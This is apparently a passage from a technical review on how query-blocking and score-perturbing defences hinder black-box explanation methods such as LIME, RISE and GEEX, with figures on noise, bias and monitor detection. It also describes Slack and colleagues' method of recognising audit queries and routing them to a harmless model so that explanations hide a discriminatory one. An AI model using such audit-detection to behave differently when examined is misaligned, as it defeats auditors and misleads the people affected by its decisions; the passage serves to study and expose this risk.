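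DLD adds both noise and bias. Different masks land in different bands almost at random, which gives the returned margin a standard deviation of about 1.7 around its average. With 1,000 masks, this noise causes an error of 0.11 in a LIME coefficient. If hiding all 50 superpixels would lower the margin by 10, the average coefficient should be 0.2, so many coefficients would be hard to tell from noise. Within one interval, the average returned margin changes only a fifth as much as the true margin, a bias that more queries do not correct.

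Gradient confusion changes the scores most. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Javeri and colleagues added up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. The average sum was 0.58 for gradient confusion, which is their defence, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. A sum of 0.58 means that the defence moved 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. Gradient confusion always gives the same input the same false scores, so averaging repeated answers cannot recover the true ones. An auditor would not discover the problem by comparing explanations from two halves of the queries either, because the same bias affects both.

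Monitors can also stop an explanation before it finishes. If a service blocked an account after 50 similar queries, half of the successful Square Attacks in Krone and colleagues' test on Inception v3 would already have finished, while a LIME explanation with 1,000 queries would be 5% complete.

Whether an explanation triggers the alarm depends on what the monitor compares. Two NES queries with a radius of 0.001 are about 0.7 apart in $\ell_2$ distance on an image of 299 by 299 pixels. Two GEEX queries are about 220 apart before any clipping, slightly farther than two images with random, unrelated pixels, so a monitor that compared plain pixel distance would miss them. But averaging blocks of 16 by 16 pixels reduces independent noise from 0.3 to about 0.02, so a monitor that compared the resulting thumbnails would find thousands of near-copies of the same photograph. LIME is easier to detect.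 Two random masks agree on half the superpixels on average, so about half the pixels in the two images are identical, and fingerprints of small pieces would match.

Penalties for flagged content also fall on auditors. To explain why a filter rejected an image, an auditor has to submit many altered copies of it. If the explanation takes 1,000 queries and the filter still rejects half of the copies, the auditor makes 500 flagged queries, about twice as many as a median RayS attack makes.

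### Models that recognise explanation queries

The large changes that protect explanations from noise also make the explainers' queries easy to recognise. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can exploit this. LIME and KernelSHAP create artificial inputs by combining feature values in ways that seldom occur in real data. Slack and colleagues trained a classifier to tell these inputs from real ones, then used it to send real inputs to a discriminatory model and artificial inputs to a harmless one. The explanations then described mainly the harmless model, although the discriminatory model made the decisions about real people.

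These experiments used tables of personal data and show only that such deception is possible. RISE and GEEX may be vulnerable too, since images with grey patches or strong noise are easy to distinguish from ordinary photographs. Smaller perturbations would be harder to recognise, but a defence's noise and altered scores disturb them most.

A provider could give auditors a separate account without noise, altered scores or monitoring. That would remove the obstacles these defences unintentionally create, but it would also tell a dishonest provider which queries come from an auditor. An auditor could detect special treatment of the account by sending some of the same inputs through an ordinary account and comparing the answers. This check would not expose a model like Slack and colleagues', which identifies audit queries from the inputs themselves.
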